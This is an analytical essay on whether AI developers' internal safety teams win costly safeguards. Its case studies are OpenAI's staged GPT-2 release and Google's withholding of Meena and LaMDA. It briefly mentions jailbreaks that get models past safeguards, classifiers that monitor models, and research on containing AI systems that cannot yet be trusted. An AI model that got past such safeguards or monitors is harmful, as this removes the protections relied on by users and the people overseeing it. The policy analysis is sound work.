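# Costly safeguards that internal safety teams got frontier AI developers to adopt

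## The claim that insiders win only cheap concessions, and how to test it

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), and Google DeepMind (Gemini). They spend enormous sums training each model, sell access to it, and usually release a better one within months.

The same companies employ people to find or reduce the harm their models could do. Some work on a red team, which deliberately attacks or misuses a model to find its dangers before anyone else does. Others build filters against dangerous requests, write the policies that govern release, or do research on alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue what its developers intend. "Internal safety team" here means all of these people, whatever their department. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, from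 a filter on questions about pathogens to a decision not to release the model.

Many industry observers think these teams win only concessions that require little sacrifice from the company. On this view, safety staff get their filters and research budget, but the product still ships when executives planned. Several episodes look like exceptions. In 2019, for instance, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, months apart. People make different versions of this claim, and whether these episodes are exceptions depends on the version.

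### The argument and who makes it

Set out as an argument, the view has two premises:

1. Safety staff can advise, test and object, but executives decide, and staff seldom hold a veto.
2. Developers compete, and one that gives up time or revenue loses ground to those that do not.

The conclusion that a developer adopts a safeguard only when it costs little or pays for itself rests on the further assumption that executives care more about competition than about anything the safety team could tell them. That may often be true, but this is where the argument can fail, because an executive may already share the staff's fears, or a test result may frighten one who did not.

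The sharpest form of the first premise comes from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to contain AI systems nobody can yet trust. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Shlegeris imagined a careless, rushed developer with ten employees who worry seriously about losing control of its models. Those ten "don't have much political capital". They might get 3% of the company's computing power, and whatever they build must not inconvenience colleagues, because "if the techniques make someone else's workflow harder, they'll be rolled back". Shlegeris called this scenario "scarily plausible" but did not claim that it describes every existing company. One commenter on the post exempted Anthropic, arguing that many people there would try to put reasonable safety techniques in place.

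Other readers thought even this was too hopeful. One of them, drawing on experience at Google, estimated that the ten employees would likely get nearer 0.3% of computing power, and wrote that there are "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody's work harder. If that is right, a team limited to measures that burden nobody would achieve almost nothing. But the claim that insiders win only such measures would also be easier to refute, because every useful safeguard now in force must have burdened somebody, and the company let it stand anyway.

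Plenty of testimony supports the second premise, much of it from people who have just left these companies. Joe Benton quit Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 and wrote, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), that "competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety". According to Benton, acquaintances in safety research feel trapped because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned around the start of October with a similar complaint, reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Robinson described former colleagues as smart people who "try to make good choices" at a company that "sprints from one launch to the next".

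Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast in February 2026 that the company makes its commercial position harder with "all this safety stuff we do" (quoted by Savine in *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*). His remark supports the premise that developers are under commercial pressure, but it counts against the conclusion that insiders win only cheap concessions, since he was describing costs that the company already bears. However, a chief executive would also like customers and recruits to believe that the company bears such costs.

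Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued that safety-minded researchers should quit the frontier companies in an open letter of 8 October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He granted that there are "real reasons to continue", above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he wrote that the companies' safety efforts "are not sufficiently slowing a dangerous race" and sometimes conflict with the goal of releasing the next model. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic a month earlier, on an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who focus on trying to make their own work as safe as they can. Bengio was also recruiting. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer kinds of AI, and he told readers that LawZero and similar groups lack people like them.

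Bengio's complaint is quite different from the one about cheap concessions. A company could hold a model back for two months, at great expense, because its safety staff insisted, and the race that worries Bengio would go on much as before. A single case therefore can't answer him, but it can refute the flat claim that staff never win anything expensive. Neither Bengio nor Shlegeris makes the claim in that form, though the argument above leads directly to it.

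The words "or pays for itself" at the end of the conclusion are important. A reader of *Ten people on the inside* pointed out that some safety measures improve the product, for example by catching jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Critics say that developers also gain publicity. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the company "played the media like a fiddle" when it called a model too dangerous to release and later sold it with guardrails. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he traces this tactic back to GPT-2.

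Publicity surely has some value, but the claim that insiders win only cheap concessions can't be tested if a doubter can dismiss every expensive safeguard as good publicity. The doubter needs some sign that executives expected the gain from publicity to cover the safeguard's cost, such as an internal forecast or customers who chose the company for its caution. Favourable headlines aren't enough, because a safeguard adopted out of sincere concern for safety would attract them too.

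### The case for staying

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic, accepts most of this argument. He disputes that cheap measures are unimportant, but does little to challenge the claim that insiders win only cheap ones. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he described three things a frontier company can do: develop cheap, practical safety measures that other companies might adopt, try out policies that regulators could later make compulsory, and gather data about what advanced AI can do. He thinks a company can get "very big safety benefits" from "very small amounts" of "safety tax", the field's term for the price of safety in money or performance. Wiblin, the host, picks this out as the interview's key insight. The plan depends on low cost, because rivals will not copy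 a safeguard that ruins their margins.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind goes further. In *Safety researchers should take public stance*, a 2025 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, the researcher wrote that having an impact inside a lab is "doable", though it depends heavily on the person and the role. The impact comes partly through research and partly through pushing the organisation "to be safer in various targeted ways". The researcher argued that public calls for a ban on advanced AI would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues, and that annoying them would use up the influence that makes the job worthwhile. This is probably the best reply from someone who stays, because it ties influence to particular decisions, which outsiders can at least try to check. But the researcher doesn't say how much the lab gave up in making those decisions.

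Critics in the same discussion answered that a company that stops its researchers from publicly calling the situation reckless is unlikely to let them change much in private. The researcher thought this inference weak, because large companies routinely guard their press coverage, and that caution is poor evidence about how they make safety decisions. Companies also differ in what they let staff say publicly. When Coxon resigned, key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

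According to Rohin Shah, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, the bottleneck used to be finding the ideal approach. Now, in Wiblin's summary of an interview with Shah, it is to "land the obvious useful thing inside a complicated organisation". If Shah is right, some of what looks to outsiders like executives refusing to pay for safety is the ordinary friction of changing a large production system.

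### What a counterexample must show

An episode counts against the claim only if the developer adopted the safeguard and kept it long enough to matter. A developer that promises to pause in a future emergency gives up very little until the emergency arrives.

The cost must also have been material, meaning a noticeable share of the developer's revenue, time, computing power, staff or usefulness at the time. Ten million dollars is negligible for a company with billions in sales but could bankrupt a young one. Cost here means what executives expected when they decided. If they adopted a safeguard that they thought would hurt badly, they were willing to accept a large cost, even if it turned out harmless. Ruinous losses from a safeguard they thought would be free show only that they forecast badly.

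The hardest thing to establish is how much difference the safety team made, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without it. The evidence is therefore always indirect. A document from before the decision in which executives planned to release the model anyway would be strong evidence, as would testimony from someone with nothing to gain. If a rival with a weaker safety team released a comparable model, that is some evidence too, but companies differ in so many ways that the comparison rarely isolates the team's effect. Accounts from staff deserve some discount because people tend to overrate their part in events, and so do accounts from executives, who have a motive to credit the safety team whenever restraint makes the company look thoughtful.

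### Kinds of cost, and sales deferred against sales lost

Delay is the cost that outsiders notice first. The others are easier to miss:

- Lost sales follow when the developer turns away customers or forbids a whole kind of use.
- Inference cost is the computing cost of running a trained model for users. It rises when a deployment classifier, a separate AI system that reads what goes into and comes out of the model and blocks dangerous exchanges, has to read every message.
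- False positives are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. One of them costs almost nothing, but a biologist who meets several a day may take her work to a competitor.
- Staff time goes into building and testing the safeguard, and the engineers who do it cannot work on the product.
- Ground lost to rivals can outlast the safeguard itself, because customers who have moved may not come back.

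These costs overlap, so simply adding them up would count some money twice. The overlap between delay and lost sales causes the most confusion, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $50 million a week for 20 weeks, or $1 billion in all, before a rival releases a better one and sales fall to nothing. The developer's safety staff then win a four-week delay for more testing. If the rival's release also slips by four weeks, the developer's sales are only deferred. It still collects the full $1 billion but loses the use of the money for four weeks, which at an interest rate of 10% a year costs about $8 million ($1 billion × 0.10 × 4/52). If the rival releases on its original date, the developer has only 16 weeks of sales and collects $800 million. It loses $200 million, roughly 26 times as much, although the delay looks identical from outside.

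The loss from a real delay probably falls somewhere between these figures. Some buyers will wait, which reduces the loss, and others will stay with the rival for years, which increases it. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, argues that developers recoup a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so "every week of delay" leaves them less time to do so. This is a reason to lean towards the larger figure. Ball was arguing against government limits on who may use new models and had a reason to stress the damage, but his reasoning seems right for a market in which models become outdated this quickly.

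An estimate of what a safeguard cost a developer also has to account for how else the developer used, or could have used, its chips. A chip serving one model cannot serve another, and Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* (2026) argues that for the big cloud companies the real cost of computing power is the other use they give up. By the same reasoning, an inference-heavy safeguard is expensive when chips are scarce, because each chip running a classifier could be serving a paying customer. Withholding a model, however, is cheaper than it looks, because the developer can use the idle chips for something else. If the developer in the example can use them to sell $30 million a week of access to older models, the four-week delay costs $80 million rather than $200 million.

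### Where a safeguard comes from

A developer can end up with an expensive safeguard by at least three routes, and only one of them clearly contradicts the claim.

A safety team may persuade reluctant executives. Doubters say this does not happen, so one well-documented instance would refute the strict version of their view.

Or the executives may already want the safeguard. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and several of its leaders have worried about catastrophic risk since before the company existed. When leaders like these accept a costly safeguard, their decision undermines the assumption that competition outweighs everything else, but the safety team may have contributed little to it. Even a willing executive still has to learn that a particular model is dangerous, though, and the safety team usually runs the test. Constantin notes that OpenAI shelved the launch of a model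 in autumn 2026 after it failed the company's own safety tests. In a case like that, the staff who designed the tests may have mattered a great deal without persuading anyone. Staff can also influence a safeguard years before it takes effect. Anthropic wrote a policy in 2023 that promised stronger protections for more dangerous models and activated them in May 2025, so whoever shaped the policy contributed to the later cost.

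Outsiders may also force the safeguard on the company. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic take models down. The restriction was costly, but it is not evidence of internal staff's influence. Two critics of the measure, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, predicted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* that unexplained controls "will make companies slow-walk new models". If they are right, the government will have indirectly caused some later delays that companies present as voluntary. A lawsuit, a large customer or bad press could have the same effect.

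Most decisions involve more than one of these routes. An executive who half wants a safeguard may agree to it after a red team produces an alarming result and a regulator asks a question, and the records probably won't show which of these was decisive.

### Costly signals

A developer that accepts a costly safeguard may also be sending a message. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applies to AI a theory that political scientists developed for threats and promises between states. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* sets out the basic problem, which is that nobody can credibly report private information to listeners who know the speaker has a reason to mislead them. Careful and reckless companies can both announce that they take safety seriously, so it takes a costly signal to tell them apart. CSET defines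 this as a statement or action that will cause the sender political, reputational or financial harm if the sender backs down.

The paper describes four mechanisms. A sender ties its hands when it makes a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models, that it cannot break without embarrassment. The sender incurs sunk costs at the start, as with a large investment in testing facilities. Installment costs come later, as when a company commits to sustained verification of its systems. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can offset them over time; one of the paper's examples is investment in interpretable models. A real safeguard often combines several of these mechanisms. For example, the money a company spends developing a deployment classifier is a sunk cost, and the computing power the classifier uses every day is closer to an installment cost.

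A costly signal is not necessarily a costly safeguard. A company that ties its hands with a public commitment is penalized only if it breaks its word, so the commitment can be a strong signal for years without the company giving anything up. CSET also warns that not all signals are intentional. A company may delay a model because it is short of chips or because the model is not very good, and outsiders may read the delay as caution.

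A former OpenAI employee, commenting on *Ten people on the inside*, wrote that many of the policies safety people push for, including some the employee had once pushed for, were "mostly kayfabe", a wrestling term for keeping up a staged performance. In the employee's view, these policies had value as costly signals but did little to reduce risk directly. Such a measure could pass the test for cost and still be a poor safeguard.

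Signalling theory also weakens the case made by the companies' defenders. A developer benefits when a costly safeguard convinces customers, recruits and regulators of its good intentions. A more expensive safeguard is more convincing, so the company may get more back. This is an academic version of the doubters' claim that a safeguard "pays for itself". Even a signal that proves a company's sincerity is evidence about the company as a whole, and does not show whether the safety team, the chief executive or the board wanted to send it.

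### What the public gets to see

All the evidence on these questions is skewed, because companies publicise their restraint but don't announce when executives refuse a safety team's request for, say, another month of testing. TIME's April 2026 article *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, for example, was about models that OpenAI and Anthropic had openly restricted.

The people who lost such arguments also mostly keep quiet. One participant in the discussion of Shlegeris's post, who has talked to many people who left AI companies over insufficient caution, says most of them have not directly criticised their former employers. Those who stay need permission to give interviews, and the Google DeepMind researcher in *Safety researchers should take public stance* adds that communications departments often require the right to edit podcasts. The two sides dispute why OpenAI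 dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, but the dismissals give other safety researchers another reason to be careful about what they say.

Public resignations correct some of this bias but introduce another, since people who got what they wanted seldom leave in protest. Some victories also stay hidden, because when a team talks executives out of a product at the planning stage, there is nothing to announce. Judgements from habitual critics therefore deserve extra weight, though there are few of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the company frustrating and often disappointing, but says it sometimes does things he appreciates, "including at substantial cost". He too relies largely on what the companies and their staff have chosen to disclose.

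One sound counterexample is enough to refute the claim that safety staff never win anything expensive, even if many of their defeats were never made public. But the published cases cannot settle whether such wins are rare, because nobody outside the companies knows how many requests the executives turned down.

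## 2019: OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that continues a given piece of text. OpenAI trained it solely to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of writing from 8 million web pages. The company announced it on 14 February 2019 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications*, and in the same post declined to publish the full model. It published a much smaller version that day, two larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

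OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is the earliest well-known case of a developer holding back a language model for fear of misuse. It is also unusual because OpenAI had no product at the time and normally gave its models away.

### What GPT-2 could do

OpenAI's best-known sample began with two invented sentences about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued them as a news story in which a biologist, Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, finds the valley where the unicorns live. Earlier systems became incoherent much sooner. On subjects common on the web, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half of GPT-2's attempts were reasonable. It did much worse on technical subjects, and some samples described fires burning under water.

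Developers could also steer the model by fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower set of texts). OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then generate reviews for a chosen product category and star rating. The same procedure would work for propaganda. OpenAI said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, post abuse on social media, and send spam or phishing messages (which trick people into revealing passwords or other sensitive information). People already did all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that a program that could write passable text very cheaply would let one person do the work of many.

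Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended the decision in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He gave the example of fake comments that had flooded the US communications regulator in support of ending its net neutrality rules. Readers could spot them because they followed almost the same template, but a model like GPT-2 could word every comment differently.

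### Four releases in nine months

In 2019, AI researchers often published a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, along with their paper. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's permission, and the developer can't take them back. A developer who is unsure about a model therefore has good reason to release a weak version first.

In February OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2 with a technical paper and some code for generating text. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the larger versions, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it first called the approach staged release, meaning that it would publish the larger versions one at a time and look for harm between releases.

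| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples from all four sizes, for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Report on the release so far and a model agreement for sharing with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's output |

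The number of parameters, or weights, is a rough measure of a model's size. OpenAI first said the three smaller GPT-2 models had 117, 345 and 762 million parameters but later restated the figures, so both sets appear in accounts of the release.

OpenAI made its decision in May partly because it thought the 355-million-parameter version carried much less risk than the full model, and partly because it thought many others could already train something similar. The second reason became more important as the year went on.

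### What OpenAI and its partners found

Between releases, OpenAI gave a few outside groups access to the larger versions. By August it had four research partners. Cornell University was studying how easily readers believe synthetic text, the Middlebury Institute use by extremists, the University of Oregon bias, and the University of Texas at Austin detection after fine-tuning. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Irene Solaiman and colleagues, August 2019, revised November 2019) reports the results.

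Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell asked people whether news articles seemed credible. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had first picked some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

The Cornell team also had people score text from three of the models for credibility, on a scale up to 10. OpenAI reported in November that the 355-million-parameter version got 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The first doubling in size added 0.65 points and the second 0.19, and OpenAI said this small second gain made it more inclined to release the full model. That argument works only if the 774-million version is already public. A developer could use it to justify releasing almost anything, as long as each version was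 only slightly more convincing than the one before.

The other hope was that websites could reliably recognise machine-written text, which would make releasing the model matter less. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* reported that a simple classifier could tell the smallest model's unrestricted output from human writing with 88% accuracy, but the full model's with only 74%. OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. The company still thought this was too low for a detector working alone, and had estimated in August that a deployed system would need 99.9% to 99.99%.

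A hypothetical example shows why 95% accuracy is not enough. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, 1% of them written by a model, and its detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 posts by real people, so about five in six flagged posts are by real people. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 990 others.

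The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing and showed that each version could produce propaganda for its ideology. OpenAI meanwhile watched for real-world misuse and found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written code for this or run a campaign. The company acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat, which is a fair caveat because competent propagandists hide their work.

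None of these findings seems to have stopped a release. In August, OpenAI wrote that the credibility research made it generally more cautious, but it wrote this in the post announcing a version twice as large as the last. In November, it published the next version despite evidence that extremists could adapt the model and that detectors weren't good enough. The stages did give OpenAI an option to stop, which it never had to use. It said in August that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plans. Such an option restricts a developer less than a fixed promise to withhold a model.

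### Other groups rebuild the model

Delay protected the public only as long as nobody else published an equivalent model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several developers still followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, then a small chatbot company, withheld the largest version of its model. The Israeli firm AI21 did the same, although it thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and at first published only its smaller versions.

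In June 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had rebuilt the full model, which OpenAI was still withholding, and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. Toby Shevlane recounts this in his doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, for which he interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. Rebuilding the model took Leahy roughly 200 hours and about $43,000 worth of computing, which Google gave him for free. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, spoke to him the next day and described how propagandists might use such a model. Leahy was better informed after the conversation but still inclined to publish.

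Leahy changed his mind because of a call with Buck Shlegeris, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later wrote *Ten people on the inside*. Shlegeris told him that GPT-2 would probably do little harm, but that future models might do a great deal and the field needed a habit of letting developers take their time. Leahy withheld his model, which turned out to be much worse than OpenAI's.

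On 22 August, shortly after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-parameter model that came close to OpenAI's original. The software company Salesforce released a slightly larger one in September. So for the last eleven weeks of OpenAI's staged release, anyone who wanted a model of roughly this quality could download one.

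Competition contributed to this. Google also supplied the Brown students' computing, and Gokaslan told Shevlane that the company wanted people to use models like GPT-2 because they showed off its chips. Google had no competing product to sell, but it gained when other people copied OpenAI's model, and this incentive shortened the period in which the safeguard was effective.

### Who argued for holding back

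In 2018, about a year before the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI staff helped write a long report on malicious uses of AI, which raised the question of whether researchers should sometimes delay publication for security reasons. Soon afterwards the company adopted a charter in which it said it expected to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew. OpenAI quoted that sentence when it announced GPT-2.

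According to a senior member of OpenAI, to whom Shevlane gives a pseudonym, staff spent much of 2018 playing with the model and wondering whether they had made deepfakes for text. Some opposed releasing it before the US midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, this employee sat in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May, was startled by how good it had become, and posted samples for colleagues without picking the best ones. The samples alarmed a number of employees far more than the earlier discussion had, though no formal test or threshold was involved.

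Clark and Dario Amodei were among those who argued against releasing the full model, according to a summary of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) on Pedro Doria's wiki. They argued that people might misuse it and that OpenAI needed to set norms before models became much stronger. The summary describes this as the company's first major fight over secrecy and release. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI, gave The Gradient a milder account at the time. He said there had been a lot of internal discussion and that, in his experience, people who initially favoured release tended to soften after thinking about the risks.

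It is less clear who made the decision. Seven people signed the announcement, including Clark and Miles Brundage, who worked on policy, Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu, who helped build the model, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. Amodei, who also signed, was a senior research leader as well as a safety advocate, so the case for caution did not come from a junior team appealing to management. Another co-founder, Greg Brockman, commented on a draft. The leadership appears to have shared the decision, after an argument among colleagues. Neither the announcement nor Cammarata's account indicates that any executive was set on publishing and had to give way.

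OpenAI's staff were probably the reason it staged the release. The company had published GPT-2's predecessor in full the year before, as was the default across the field, and it changed its approach after particular people raised specific concerns. Few of the cases that follow allow as good a comparison with the developer's earlier practice.

### What the delay cost

OpenAI did not sell access to language models in 2019, so it gave up no sales. If it had wanted to sell copies, the price would have been kept down because a customer could have trained a similar model for $25,000 to $50,000 in computing, plus staff time. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000.

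The episode did not put off investors either. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, when the two largest versions of GPT-2 were still unpublished. According to Pedro Doria's wiki summary of Hao's account, GPT-2 made the company's research look commercially promising to Microsoft. Holding the weights back may even have helped a little, because an investor has less reason to pay for something that anyone can download.

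The staged release took staff time and lost OpenAI goodwill among other researchers. Staff spent months negotiating agreements, studying detection and talking to people who had copied the model. The loss of goodwill probably mattered more, since a research laboratory recruits from the community that was annoyed. In a look back at 2019, CSET recalled that many machine learning researchers saw the announcement as a deliberate effort to create hype. Many also thought it harmed academic openness, because others could not easily check the results. One researcher noted that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points and added, "So it's dangerous now." The response in policy circles was largely favourable, though.

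The delay also hurt people outside the company. Cammarata said he was sad that tinkerers who could have built applications on GPT-2 now couldn't. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output, so OpenAI was slowing down the people working on countermeasures more than the people copying it. The partnerships only partly addressed this objection, because they let four institutions study the full model while everyone else had to wait or build their own.

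The senior employee told Shevlane that OpenAI staff had known the backlash would be awful and "weren't naive about how badly this would pan out". The employee was speaking a year or more later, and hindsight may have shaped the recollection. If the account is accurate, the people who wanted to withhold the model went ahead even though they expected it to damage their reputation.

OpenAI regained much of that reputation, which makes the loss a "reducible cost" in the language of costly signals. According to the wiki's summary, Hao sees the stages as "as much political repair as safety procedure", because OpenAI turned itself from a rule-breaker into a standard-setter by releasing larger versions, working with selected researchers and publishing a report. The timing is consistent with this view, since OpenAI did not speak of stages until three months after the criticism began.

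### The charge of publicity-seeking

Critics immediately accused OpenAI of staging the release mainly as a publicity stunt. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a 2019 post on the discussion, this was the response that news coverage and Twitter amplified most. Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, whose researchers had copied the staged approach with Grover. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

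Some evidence supports the critics, suggesting that OpenAI staff wanted attention before Google got it. In January 2019, Google researchers published a post about a related system and listed generating long, realistic articles among its exciting applications. Shevlane's senior interviewee recalled reading the post and concluding that others would soon discuss the subject, so OpenAI should try to frame it first. The same person said that withholding the model was partly symbolic, a way of doing something different from the default.

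But the plan also depended on attention, because it was meant to set a public example. Clark replied in MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need many examples of how to handle high-stakes research, had none, and would have to create some. Shlegeris gave Leahy much the same reason. Even someone who thinks GPT-2 was harmless can agree that OpenAI was right to treat it as a rehearsal. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, came close to that position when she said that staged release was not particularly useful for a model so easy to copy but might set a precedent.

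The publicity made copying GPT-2 more appealing, so a quieter delay might have lasted longer. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned the model into a myth, and that copying something scary was much cooler than copying something ordinary.

Opinion remains divided on whether the caution was justified, even among people who took part. In an essay five years later, quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Clark compared the problem to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. By then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. Brundage, less apologetic, accused OpenAI in 2025 of rewriting the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way" (Fortune, *OpenAI ex policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history*, 2025). He maintained that the model had deserved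 caution given what people knew in 2019, and that its staged release had anticipated the company's later practice.

Brundage seems right that the decision shouldn't be judged in hindsight. The day after the announcement, even *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a blog post written to give the case for release, did not go as far as saying that OpenAI should have published. A safeguard can be worth having even if the danger never arrives, and what a developer gives up to adopt it is the same either way.

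### GPT-3 and the paid interface

OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3, the much larger model that followed in 2020. Customers instead sent text to OpenAI's computers through an interface and received the model's continuation. This let the company review applicants, monitor their use and cut them off, but it also let the company charge them, so the interface is a poor example of a costly safeguard. According to the summary of Hao's book on Pedro Doria's wiki, safety researchers wanted more testing before any outsider used the model, while product staff argued that controlled access was both the safest way to learn and the quickest way to earn money. The two sides were deadlocked until rumours spread that Google might soon release something comparable. OpenAI then went ahead without the extra testing, which would have been the costly safeguard.

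### How far GPT-2 counts as costly

The staged release of GPT-2 is good evidence that staff worried about misuse could change what a developer did, but much weaker evidence that they could make it give up anything valuable. The delay lasted almost nine months, about six of which had much effect, and it hurt OpenAI mainly by reducing other researchers' respect for it. That loss was probably more than trivial for a laboratory that depended on recruitment and reputation, and the staff seem to have expected it. But it was small compared with the standing OpenAI gained that year, and OpenAI received its largest investment up to that point during the delay.

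If cost means only money, GPT-2's staged release is consistent with the claim that insiders win only cheap concessions. It is a modest exception if cost includes reputation, but no customers were waiting for GPT-2, whereas many were waiting for Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic withheld it in 2026.

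## 2020 to March 2023: Chatbots held back at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI had no customers waiting for GPT-2 when it held the model back in 2019. Over the next four years, language models became chatbots that anyone could talk to and that companies hoped to sell. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed releasing one. Google's researchers had a working chatbot by 2020, but the company refused for three years to release it or its successor. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude in 2022 and used it for research. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the next seven months testing and adjusting it.

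OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, during all three delays. It had two million users before the end of December, and the companies suddenly seemed to have much more to lose by waiting. All three released their delayed chatbots in March 2023. How each company behaved in those four months gives some indication of why it had waited.

### Google refuses to release Meena and LaMDA

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started building a chatbot as a side project around 2018. Google described the chatbot, Meena, in a research paper in 2020. The team had trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversation and wanted to release it, even if only in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2.

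Google's leaders rejected the release of Meena because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on it until 2020. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had announced those principles in 2018. Nemade spoke to Miles Kruppa and Sam Schechner of The Wall Street Journal for *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* (2023), which Fox Business republished.

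Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, then joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to let outside researchers use it, to build it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, and finally to offer a public demonstration. The Assistant team ran some experiments, but the public saw only two prerecorded conversations, which Pichai showed at a conference in May 2021. In one, LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto.

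Pichai personally asked the two engineers to stay but would not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, whose chatbots play historical figures and stock characters. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, said the company considered releasing a version of the chatbot at its May 2022 conference. He said it dropped the idea when his claims caused controversy inside Google, which later fired him.

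Google treated Imagen, which generates pictures from written descriptions, similarly. Its researchers presented the program in May 2022 but withheld the code and any public demonstration, citing possible misuse and biases in the training data. OpenAI released a comparable program, DALL-E 2, that summer with filters that blocked words related to violence and nudity, which shows that Google could have restricted Imagen instead of withholding it. Asked in November about the excitement over DALL-E, Google's research vice president, Zoubin Ghahramani, called it "a little bit annoying" because Google had developed much of the same technology (MarketBeat, 2023).

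### Safety, reputation and the search business

Three people who knew about the process said Google had deemed its chatbot Meena too risky, according to an April 2023 New York Times report that Communications Today republished as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. It is hard to say which of Google's staff stopped Meena, because the report does not name a reviewer who opposed the chatbot in 2020 or describe one talking executives out of a release they wanted.

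At Google, Jen Gennai ran a Responsible Innovation group that assessed products before launch, and the Advanced Technology Review Council, made up of research and safety executives, considered the most sensitive ones. Gennai's group had documented concerns that chatbots could give false information, hurt users who became emotionally attached to them, and help people harass others on a large scale. Other employees remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users prompted it to express support for Hitler.

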